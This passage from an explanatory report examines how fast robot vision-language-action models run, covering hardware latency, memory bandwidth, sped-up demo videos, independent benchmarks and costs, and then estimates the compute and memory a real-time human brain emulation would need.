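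Even if the compressed layers had taken no time, inference would have been only 1.09 times as fast. Inference took 130 milliseconds, and for more than half of that the chip was waiting for instructions from the rest of the computer. Some of the compressed models also lost 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points of task success when the lighting, camera angle or layout of the scene changed.

Xu and colleagues sped up π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on the Jetson Thor by storing parameters in 4 bits and merging operations. The models ran 2.6 to 2.9 times faster than in PyTorch, the usual software, with its own optimisation switched on. Bukhari and colleagues had found every 4-bit version slower on the same computer. The two groups used different programs to run the compressed models, so the gain seems to depend at least as much on the program as on the number of bits. Suitable software existed for only two of the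 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested.

Developers can also give the model less to process. In *SpecPrune-VLA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues discard 60–70% of the image tokens before they reach the language model, keeping those that mattered in the previous inference or show something moving. Real robots ran 1.7 times faster and succeeded almost as often. Another option is a much smaller model, such as the one described in *TurboVLA* (2026), which runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 using less than a gigabyte of memory. Small models may handle a narrower range of tasks, which matters for forecasts of robots that can do most physical work.

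### Pairing a slow model with a fast one

The most capable general models are far too slow to control a robot directly. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a robot arm without special training. On one set of simulated tasks, the model took an average of 7.8 minutes per task, about nine times as long as specialised robot models, though the test conditions differed.

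A robot can instead call the large model rarely and leave the movements to smaller ones. *GT-VLA* (2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plans once per task and gives guidance once per skill, such as picking up an object. Small local networks then produce the movements in tens of milliseconds. The large model's delay matters little as long as its plan stays valid. But if something unexpected happens during a skill, the robot has to rely on the small networks to respond.

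A single model can also be split this way, with its language model updating a few times a second and its action expert more often. Jiang and colleagues estimate that limiting π0's language model to five updates a second would let the Jetson Thor produce chunks 1.46 times as often. With a B100, a data-center chip, the rate would rise by a factor of 2.26 over a fast wired network, but only 1.06 over a 5G mobile connection, where sending the images takes most of the time.

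### On the robot or on a server

The same researchers calculated how quickly π0 could run in different places. The times below are theoretical minimums for turning an image into movements. The fastest real program they checked against their calculations reached 73–83% of the calculated speed.

| Chip | Location and connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor | on the robot | 53 ms |
| B100 | nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
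| B100 | nearby server, 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 | nearby server, 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 | cloud, fast wired connection | 23 ms |
| B100 | distant cloud, 4G | 273 ms |

A server usually responds faster than a computer on the robot, even with the network delay, unless the mobile connection is slow or the data center is far away. But a robot that depends on a server is only as reliable as its connection, and some owners won't want to send camera images from their homes or factories.

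The advantage of a server grows with the size of the model. By the same calculations, a version with 9 billion parameters would take 256 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor, whereas a B100 could run one with 81 billion in 104 milliseconds. If the robot starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends, its longest reaction time is twice as long, 208 milliseconds, plus the network delay. A model 30 times the size of π0 could therefore react about as fast as a person (250 milliseconds), at least in theory. This is some evidence against the economic model described earlier, which assumes that for a few physical tasks no amount of computation is enough.

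A robot that has to remember what it saw earlier needs more computation. π0 uses only the current images. Keeping the images from 1,000 earlier moments would raise the minimum time from 53 to 768 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor, and from 3 to 85 milliseconds on a B100.

Chip rental is a minor cost for small models. Tang and colleagues measured 23 milliseconds per inference on an H100, so one chip could serve four robots at ten inferences a second each. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, each robot's share is 75 cents an hour. But the 81-billion-parameter model would take up a whole B100 for each robot.

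### When memory speed decides

When servers get cheaper, operators can run larger models by splitting each one across several chips. A battery-powered robot can't add chips as easily. The Jetson Thor draws up to 130 watts, while Nvidia's RTX 5090 can draw 575. To save power, the Thor uses memory that delivers only 273 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,792 for the RTX 5090.

*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives the theoretical minimum running time of one model on two processors. It is 108 milliseconds on the RTX 5090, where arithmetic is the limit, and 340 milliseconds on the Thor, where memory is the limit. The Thor's minimum is longer even though its arithmetic speed is slightly higher, at 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s against 2.1 × 10^14.

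New generations of robot computers have also improved unevenly. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) lists the Thor's predecessor, the Jetson Orin, at about 4.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and 203 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. It estimates that running π0.5 five times a second would use nearly all of the Orin's practical capacity. The Thor does arithmetic about six times as fast but reads memory only a third faster. A forecaster who counted FLOP/s per dollar would therefore greatly overestimate how much faster the action expert can run.

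If the long-run trends for server hardware also hold for robots, arithmetic will become ten times faster in about four years, but memory will take about ten years to improve as much. A robot maker who wanted to run a model ten times larger on board at the same speed would have to wait about ten years, unless developers found a way to read fewer bytes from memory.

For now, better software could speed up robot models considerably without new chips. After Xu and colleagues optimised two models on the Thor, the action expert used more than half of the available memory speed, but the stages that process images and long instructions reached only 6–42% of what the hardware allowed. In GR00T N1.7, preparing images on the CPU went from 12% to 39% of the total time because everything else had become faster.

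When reading from memory is the bottleneck, the number of passes affects total time far more than the amount of computation in each. Jiang and colleagues calculate that making the chunk five times longer would add only 11% to π0's total time on a B100, because the chip reads the same parameters either way. Five times as many refinement passes would more than double the total time.

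## Sped-up robot videos and human working speed

Companies often speed up their robot videos, so viewers can easily overestimate how fast the robots work. Tang and colleagues, who developed the VLASH method, say that playback at 5 to 10 times real speed is common. In real time, robots that handle objects usually take 3 to 10 times as long as a person, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review published by Epoch AI.

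### What fast playback hides

In a video played at ten times real speed, a robot that stops for 100 milliseconds to wait for its model seems to stop for 10, which is less than one frame of ordinary video, so stop-and-go motion looks continuous. A robot that spends six seconds missing a cup, backing up and trying again seems to correct itself in 0.6 seconds. If someone moves the cup and the robot takes a full second to respond, it seems to respond in a tenth of a second, faster than people normally react. Viewers can usually tell that a video is sped up if it shows people or falling objects, but many videos show neither.

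Some companies label the speed of their videos. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (2025), for example, includes a video labeled "2.5x speed". Correcting for the speed is harder when it varies, as it did in a Skild AI video of a robot putting earphones into their case. Rivière and Denain could say only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person.

### How to judge a demonstration

Besides the playback speed, a viewer needs to know:

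- whether the video has cuts
- how often the robot succeeds over many trials
- whether a person operated it remotely or stepped in to help
- whether it had already trained on the same objects in the same place

Editing can hide failures, so a long uncut video is better evidence than a short clip. The robot maker Figure released an hour of uncut video of a humanoid handling parcels on a conveyor belt. The company claimed 95% accuracy, and Rivière and Denain could see that the robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

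A video of one success is little evidence of how often a robot succeeds. Physical Intelligence filmed its robots doing a set of difficult household tasks, such as opening a lock with a key, and reported an average success rate of 52%. Small trials are also weak evidence. If a robot succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 60% to 98%. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per task and that none gave confidence intervals. Measuring a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 trials.

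Remote operation can be hard to spot. Rivière and Denain thought that 1X's Neo humanoid was not acting on its own in a video of it watering plants. Other robots need help only occasionally. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that ran by itself 92% of the time, leaving almost five minutes of every hour when it didn't.

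Robots also tend to do much better in scenes they have trained on. In the key demonstration, the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. Even small changes to a scene can hurt performance. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, moving a camera to the side of the workspace opposite one of the containers cut the completion rate of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 by 22 percentage points.

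### Moving faster than the demonstrations

Most robot models learn by imitating people who steer a robot remotely (teleoperation). The operators steer slowly to avoid mistakes and because the robot's arms respond with a delay, and the model copies their pace.

In *Realtime-VLA V2*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a shirt-folding model at one, two and three times the speed of its demonstrations and recorded when a person had to intervene. Failures rose sharply with speed, but most of them happened while the robot was folding the sleeves. The robot could perform much of the remaining motion at three or even four times the demonstration speed.

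The researchers then let operators speed the robot up when it was doing well and slow it down before a difficult step, and a program learned from these choices. After each day's practice, the operators started again from the faster speeds the program had learned. The robot came close to human speed on three tasks: folding a shirt, fitting circuit boards into a holder with a margin of about 0.2 millimetres, and latching parts into a fixture. The comparison favours the robot somewhat, because the researchers asked people to move in the same style as the robot, at a comfortable pace. The researchers also work for the robotics company Dexmal and timed their own system.

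In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark the parts of the demonstration videos that needed care. They removed many intermediate positions from the other parts before training, so the robot learned from a faster version of the same movement. These robots finished five tasks 2.18 times as fast on average as robots trained on the original demonstrations. In one task, inserting a plug, the time fell from 46 seconds to 19 and the success rate rose from 53% to 63%.

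When the researchers increased the speed further, the success rate fell by almost 30% on the two tasks they tested. The robots hardly finished any sooner, because correcting mistakes used up the time saved. *VOLT* compares robots only with other robots. If a robot starts out five times slower than a person, a 2.18-fold speedup still leaves it 2.3 times slower.

Other methods have produced similar or larger gains. *SAIL* (2025) reports real robots moving up to 3.2 times as fast as their demonstrations. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a program that learns a better pace from faster demonstrators, including people who move a handheld gripper directly. A robot using this method stacked three cups in about 3.5 seconds, 4.2 times as fast as *SAIL*'s, and succeeded more than twice as often. Training on only the fastest demonstrations, which were 1.5 times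 as fast, made the robot just 1.07 times as fast.

### Developers' own figures

The highest rates come from robots with narrow jobs. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, which only unload boxes, together handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Rivière and Denain think each robot works faster than a person. China Post says humanoids at a mail center in Guangzhou sort up to 1,200 parcels an hour, according to Okdiario's *Humanoid robots are sorting China's mail at 1,200 parcels per hour*. The average over a shift may be much lower.

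RoboHorizon reports that a robot using Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model packed 165 products an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. Generalist AI says its GEN-1 model completes tasks about three times as fast as earlier models, with an average success rate of 99%, according to The Robot Report. Neither speed figure comes with a comparison to human workers.

Even when a developer compares its robot's speed with a human's, the figure can be hard to interpret. DYNA Robotics had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, and Rivière and Denain put its speed at 60% of a human's. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so the percentage is right only if a person takes about a minute to fold one.

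Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech puts its Walker S2 humanoid at 30–50% of a factory worker's productivity and hopes to reach 80% by 2027. UBTech has little reason to understate its own product's performance, so 30–50% is probably not an underestimate.

### Independent measurements

The most useful independent test is PhAIL, run by Positronic Robotics, which did not develop any of the four models it tested. A robot arm had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one container to another, with 30 seconds allowed per item. The operators did not know which model was running. Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL* gives these results:

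| Worker | Items per hour | Items completed | Time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

The best model was 21 times slower than a person working by hand and 5 times slower than a person operating the same robot. Arkhangelskiy later counted failures as lost time and put the gap between the model and the human operator at about seven times. Positronic trained each model with its published default settings, and the models' developers could probably get better results. The test also covers only one kind of work.

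Rivière and Denain compared a wider range of tasks in February 2026:

| Task | Robot's speed compared with a person |
|---|---|
| Loading a dishwasher (Figure) | about 40% slower |
| Making a sandwich | 2.5 times slower |
| Folding towels | about 5 times slower |
| Opening a lock with a key | about 5 times slower |
| Folding jeans | at least 10 times slower |
| Taking out the trash | about 10 times slower |
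| Folding an inside-out T-shirt | about 20 times slower |

These estimates rely largely on developers' videos. The judgement is independent, but the developers chose what to film.

### Which delays can faster computing fix?

Yang and colleagues divide a robot's movements into two kinds. A movement is "control bounded" if the motors could go faster but the robot would make too many mistakes because new instructions arrive too late. Faster chips or software can help with these movements. A movement is "motion bounded" if the motors are already near their speed or acceleration limits. Most of the shirt-folding run was motion bounded after the researchers optimised it. Their arm also lagged about 150 milliseconds behind its commands, longer than the 97 milliseconds that π0.5 took to compute in Physical Intelligence's mobile robot. Software can partly compensate for the lag by exaggerating the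 commands.

PhAIL's results give a rough idea of how much each cause contributes. A person is four times slower when operating the robot than when working by hand. No AI model is involved, so this part of the gap comes from the arm, the gripper and the awkwardness of remote control. A model that only matched the teleoperator would be just as slow. But faster-than-demonstration methods show that a model can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from, so some of this gap can close without better motors.

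Contact with objects also limits how fast robots can work. In one of the *VOLT* tasks, the robot carried a tower of loose blocks, which fell over if the arm moved too fast, and a faster chip would not make the tower more stable. The same physics slows people down, so contact explains less of the speed gap between robots and people than it first appears to, though human hands are better at feeling when something is about to slip.

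Safety can also limit speed. An arm that moves twice as fast hits with four times the energy. Amazon's Vulcan, which handles warehouse goods at close to human speed, works in an area that people don't enter. Quicker reactions may help a robot avoid a collision, but Roshni Lulla of the Institute for Humane Robotics doubts that they necessarily make it safer. In Live Science's *New AI technique helps robots complete tasks twice as fast*, she calls for tests with a person in the room.

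### A simple extrapolation

Suppose all of a robot's slowness came from computing, and its speed rose by a factor of 1.49 a year, in line with the price-performance of AI chips. A 5-fold gap would then close in 4.0 years, a 10-fold gap in 5.8 years, and PhAIL's 21-fold gap in 7.6 years.

This is a poor forecast because both assumptions are wrong. Software has improved much faster than chips. The average gain in *VOLT*, which came from editing the training data, equals about two years of cheaper hardware. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports cutting a model's inference time from 62 to 22 milliseconds by reducing refinement passes from ten to two. That equals another two and a half years of cheaper hardware, though the two gains would not simply multiply, since faster inference doesn't make the arm move faster.

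Hardware limits, by contrast, tend to delay the date when robots reach human speed. Say a task takes a person 10 seconds and a robot 50, and the robot spends 15 of those waiting for its model. Even with infinitely fast chips, the robot would take 35 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the person. Robots could therefore reach human speed earlier or later than the extrapolation suggests, and the date will differ from task to task.

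### Training compute and data

Epoch AI estimates that the largest robot models for handling objects typically use about 1% as much training compute as frontier language models. It concludes that a lack of compute doesn't seem to be holding the robot models back.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (robot) | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| GR00T N1.5 (robot) | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
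| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

At Grok 4's estimated price per FLOP, training GR00T N1.5 would have cost about $600,000. Nvidia could easily have paid for a run a hundred times larger. Epoch's trend line for robot models' training compute rises about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to mid-2025, when the data end. Training compute for frontier models grew at close to the same rate, so robot models were not catching up.

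Data is the more likely limit. Language-model developers can collect trillions of words that people have already written, but someone has to record most robot data by operating a machine. Cameras also miss much of what matters, such as how hard a gripper presses. In IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Hao-Shu Fang, whose team recorded contact forces along with video, says robot models are still at a "very initial stage" compared with language models. PhAIL's results fit this view. The models moved 71 spoons an hour after 340 minutes of spoon demonstrations, but only 35 batteries an hour after 134 minutes of battery demonstrations. However, PhAIL used only four kinds of object, so some of the difference may come from how easy each is to grip.

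More computation would probably still help. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, analysed 198 papers and found that robot models improve with more data, more parameters and more training compute. Computation can also partly replace recorded data. Skild AI, for example, trains its models in large-scale simulations of many kinds of robot. Developers disagree about the bottleneck. *Compute Is Destiny*, from humanoid.guide, describes a July 2026 panel that could not agree on whether it was compute, model design, energy or synthetic data.

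### Do slow robots delay human-level AI?

If human-level AI means only cognitive work, slow robots don't directly affect when it arrives. If it includes physical work, robots have to become good enough and cheap enough to replace people. Rivière and Denain argue that even then the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without retraining, rather than speed. A robot 2.5 times slower than a person can match the person's eight-hour shift by working 20 hours a day, and a household robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

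Speed still matters for cost. A $130,000 humanoid that lasts three years at 20 hours a day costs about $6 an hour, before maintenance and electricity. If it is five times slower than a person, the work a person does in an hour costs about $30. If it is 21 times slower, as in PhAIL, that work costs about $125, plus the wages of someone who has to step in every four minutes.

People already do the physical work that AI development depends on, including work on chip factories and data centers. Slow robots would leave this work at its present pace, so they would mainly prevent a speedup that some forecasts expect, rather than delay cognitive AI. Frontier models have also improved without much help from robotics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes the two fields as only weakly connected, because robotics companies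 mostly train their own models on their own data and need only a small language model to identify objects and follow instructions.

The same essay suggests that this could change once frontier models pass some threshold of ability. They might then control robots directly or find much better ways to train robot models. In that case, forecasts based on past progress in robotics would underestimate how fast robots will improve. GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for this, since it can already operate a robot arm, though slowly.

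In *The One Nine Thesis*, the blogger Jacob Rintamaki thought robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability in general use by the end of 2026. Robots have come close to that speed on a few carefully tuned tasks, but PhAIL's best model left more than half of its items unmoved.

Even if better AI solved the remaining software problems quickly, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 in 2026. At half human productivity, 10,000 robots would do the work of 5,000 people per shift.

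## How much computing a real-time brain emulation would need

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain, not only its outputs. To run in real time, it has to compute each second of brain activity within one second. An emulation with simplified neurons and synapses would need between 3 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and several petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes), according to estimates from 2025 and 2026. An emulation that also tracked the chemistry inside each neuron could need a million times as much computing.

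All of these figures are far above the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities. An emulation has to get its results the way the brain does, whereas a program that only has to perform the same tasks can take shortcuts. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that there was none.

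An emulation running at a tenth of real time would need a tenth of the FLOP/s but the same amount of memory, because it would still have to store every synapse.

### The levels of the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed eleven levels of detail at which a program could model the brain. For most of them they estimated the computing with a simple product:

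**FLOP/s = number of parts × FLOP per update × updates per second**

They then extrapolated computer prices to find the first year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power or memory. They gave two dates for processing power, one based on the price trend for ordinary computers and the other on the faster trend for supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Arithmetic, ordinary computers | Arithmetic, supercomputers | Memory |
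|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2023 | 2008 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual spikes and synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 | 2019 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2029 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2093 | 2048 | 2034 |
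| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2100 | 2052 | 2038 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2119 | 2063 | 2043 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2201 | 2111 | 2069 |

Levels 1 and 2 model only large functional units of the brain, and level 11 models quantum effects. The roadmap gives no FLOP/s figures for these three levels.

The computing requirement rises so steeply because a finer model has more parts and needs shorter time steps. A level 3 model updates 10^13 connections 100 times a second, while a level 10 model updates 10^25 molecules 10^15 times a second.

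Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which stops at level 9. Including level 10 extends the range to 10^43, or 28 orders of magnitude instead of 15. The omission hardly matters in practice, since simulating every molecule is unrealistic even for a single neuron. Their upper figure for storage, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, is more misleading and repeats an error in the roadmap. The assumptions listed beside that figure give 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes.

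### How much detail is enough?

A program that emulates an old computer copies the bits in the computer's memory and the rules for changing them. It can ignore the electric currents in the circuits, because they affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and their approach depends on the brain having it at some level. If the chemistry of a synapse affects the rest of the brain only through the strength and timing of its signals, a short formula can replace the chemistry. But if small-scale events keep influencing large-scale ones at every level, as in turbulent fluids, no simplified model would be an emulation.

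Nobody knows where in the brain such a cut-off lies. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the invited experts expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the earliest emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. The estimates for levels 4 to 6 alone range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million.

Researchers could narrow the estimates by simulating a small nervous system at several levels of detail and looking for the least detailed version that still behaves correctly. Until they do, any single estimate for the human brain depends on a guess about how much biological detail matters.

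### How the roadmap's dates have fared

Even using the roadmap's own prices, its supercomputer dates were about seven years too early. They start from Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which reached 10^15 FLOP/s but cost about $100 million, not $1 million. The price of supercomputers per FLOP/s was falling tenfold every 3.7 years, so correcting this hundredfold error moves level 4 from 2019 to 2026.

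Actual prices have stayed between the two trends. At the end of 2025, $1 million spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 90 times the requirement for level 3 but an eleventh of the requirement for level 4. If price-performance keeps growing by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 a year, $1 million will buy the 10^18 FLOP/s needed for level 4 between late 2031 and late 2033. The level 4 figure may be too low, since multiplying the roadmap's inputs (10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second) gives 10^19 FLOP/s. The higher figure would add six to eight years.

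The memory dates were much too optimistic. Buying 8,000 terabytes for $1 million would require memory to cost 12.5 cents a gigabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that much would take 100,000 of them, which would cost about $2.6 billion at the 2025 price. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the price of an H100 also covers its processor, but a real-time emulation needs memory close to the processor.

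A budget of $1 billion would bring the roadmap's calculated dates forward by 11 to 19 years. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) later treated the level of detail needed and the budget as unknowns, and drew them at random in many simulated futures. If emulation is possible, the model gives a significant chance that it arrives before 2064. It tends to arrive early in simulations where a coarse model of the brain is enough. When it arrives later, computing is more likely to be the limiting factor.

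### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed for two combinations of neuron and synapse models, both close to what researchers use today. They didn't try to cover every level.

The simpler scenario treats each neuron as a single point whose only changing quantity is its voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage, which otherwise drifts back to a resting value, like water leaking from a bucket. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. At each time step the program calculates:

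**new voltage = old voltage + time step × (effect of inputs − leak)**

When a spike crosses a synapse, the current in the receiving neuron rises and fades along the same curve every time, however recently the synapse was last active. Simulating the current this way takes only 4 to 40 FLOP for each millisecond of brain time.

The more detailed scenario divides each neuron into five compartments, such as the cell body and sections of its branches. Each compartment has its own voltage, and current flows between neighbouring ones. This lets the model represent some of the processing in the branches before a neuron fires. The program uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations to calculate how sodium and potassium channels in each compartment open and close as the voltage changes. Simulating one compartment can take from a few hundred to more than a thousand FLOP per millisecond.

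Synapses in this scenario also change with use. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each spike uses up part of a synapse's limited resources, which recover over time, so a rapid series of spikes can have a weaker and weaker effect. In other synapses the effect grows, because each spike increases the amount of neurotransmitter released by the next. Both kinds of change fade within seconds, so they do not store a person's memories.

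### Counting synapse updates

A standard simulation updates every neuron and every synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out the calculation for the five-compartment scenario using cost data from the 2025 report. One update of a Tsodyks–Markram synapse takes about 8 FLOP:

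**1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 8 FLOP ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s**

The 86 billion neurons need about 3.45 million FLOP/s each, which adds only 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Synapses thus account for 98% of the total, although a neuron takes 43 times as much computing as a synapse.

An estimate that leaves out the synapses will be far too low. At one point in their report, Zanichelli and colleagues give around 10^14 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, which is roughly what its 70 million neurons need without the synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that summarises the report, gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 50 to 100 times as much. For a human brain, the website gives about 10^19 FLOP/s, in line with the calculation above.

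The synapse count is one of the less certain inputs. Estimates for the whole brain range from 10^14 to 10^15. The most precise count, 1.64 × 10^14, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Using 1.7 × 10^14 for the whole brain therefore leaves almost no synapses for the other regions, including the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. With 10^15 synapses, the requirement would be 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

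Converting FLOP/s into chips needs some care too. The H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s comes from special circuits for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. AI models consist mostly of such multiplications, but a brain simulation doesn't, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The essay therefore uses the speed of the H100's general-purpose circuits, 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers:

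**1.4 × 10^19 ÷ (67 × 10^12) ≈ 209,000 chips**

At their advertised peak speed, 14,000 chips would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues used that speed when they concluded that a human brain emulation was within the capabilities of xAI's original Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s. At the general-purpose speed, that cluster would provide only about half the computing needed.

This way of running the simulation would need more than 209,000 chips, because each synapse update also has to read the synapse's state from memory. If that state is 16 bytes, the chips must read 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. One H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the simulation would need nine million H100s, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. The chips would spend over 95% of their time waiting for data. Reusing data already on the chip could substantially reduce the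 number needed, and the essay's final estimate is 400,000 to a million H100s.

### Updating synapses only when spikes arrive

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the human brain typically fire a few times a second or less, so a given synapse is inactive in nearly all of the 10,000 time steps in each second.

Between spikes, a synapse's variables simply relax towards their resting values along a known curve. A current that fades after a spike, for example, follows:

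**current now = current at the last update × e^(−time elapsed ÷ time constant)**

The program can therefore wait to update the synapse until the next spike arrives, then calculate its current state in one step. The result is exact for this synapse model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* counts about 100 FLOP for each spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

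The total falls much less than 800-fold because the program must still update the neurons at every step. Their voltages change continuously, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no simple solution that would let the program skip ahead.

| | Every synapse at every step (FLOP/s) | Synapses only at spikes (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Neurons | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 |
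| Total | 1.4 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^17 |

That is a 44-fold saving. With these figures, the saving can't exceed a factor of about 46, even if the synapses took no computing, though Zanichelli and colleagues describe the saving in this scenario as several orders of magnitude.

The essay estimates a net saving of 10 to 50 times after accounting for the overhead of tracking spikes and sending them between chips. It also doubles the starting figure to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s to cover long-term learning, then halves the result because H100s handle 16-bit numbers twice as fast, giving a revised range of 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. The actual number of operations is twice that, since shorter numbers speed up the operations without reducing how many are needed.

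In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that simulations driven by spikes would be about as fast as simulations with fixed time steps. This is compatible with the large saving in the 2026 essay, which is partly due to that essay's inefficient starting point. Sandberg and Bostrom's fixed-step formula already counted synapse computation only when a spike passed through, so driving the simulation by spikes couldn't reduce it further. Updating neurons at each incoming spike doesn't help much either, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each carry one spike a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, which is the usual time step.

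Some chips work this way by design. Intel's Hala Point system, built from such chips, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to match the human brain's number of neurons, and more than 1,300 to match its number of synapses.

### Memory becomes the limit

Skipping idle synapses doesn't reduce the memory they take up. At 16 bytes each, 1.7 × 10^14 synapses need 2.7 petabytes, and the extra variables for long-term learning roughly double that, to 5 petabytes. Using 16-bit numbers where possible reduces the total to about 3.5 petabytes, or 4.5 if the learning variables have to stay at 32 bits.

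The essay's main text says that 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data must fit into chips with 80 gigabytes each, and that this takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. The division gives a different answer:

**3 to 5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 to 62,500 chips**

The lower chip counts also depend on an assumption, stated only in the appendix, that a program could delete the weakest synapses. The appendix's central figure of 20,000 chips is based on 2 petabytes, and the figure of 10,000 chips is based on 1 petabyte. Nobody has tested this kind of deletion on a detailed brain simulation. It might be harmless, but an emulation is supposed to preserve a particular person's memories, and some of these may depend on weak synapses.

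The table shows how the estimates have changed and how many H100s each would require for arithmetic at the general-purpose speed and for memory.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) | H100s for arithmetic | H100s for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, level 4 | 10^18 | 8 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| 2025, five compartments | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 | 209,000 | 34,000 |
| 2026, with long-term learning | 3 × 10^19 | 5 | 448,000 | 62,500 |
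| 2026, synapses updated at spikes | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 3.5 | 4,500–15,000 | 44,000 |
| 2026, weak synapses deleted | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 1–2 | 4,500–15,000 | 12,500–25,000 |

At $3 an hour each, 44,000 H100s would cost about $130,000 an hour. The essay's figure is $40,000 an hour, based on 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 chips, but with the simplest possible neurons. Together, 20,000 H100s would have 1.6 petabytes of memory, within the 2025 project's estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain.

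Newer chips with more memory would reduce the number needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store 3.5 petabytes. The American supercomputer El Capitan already has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so on paper it meets the revised requirements for both memory and computing speed.

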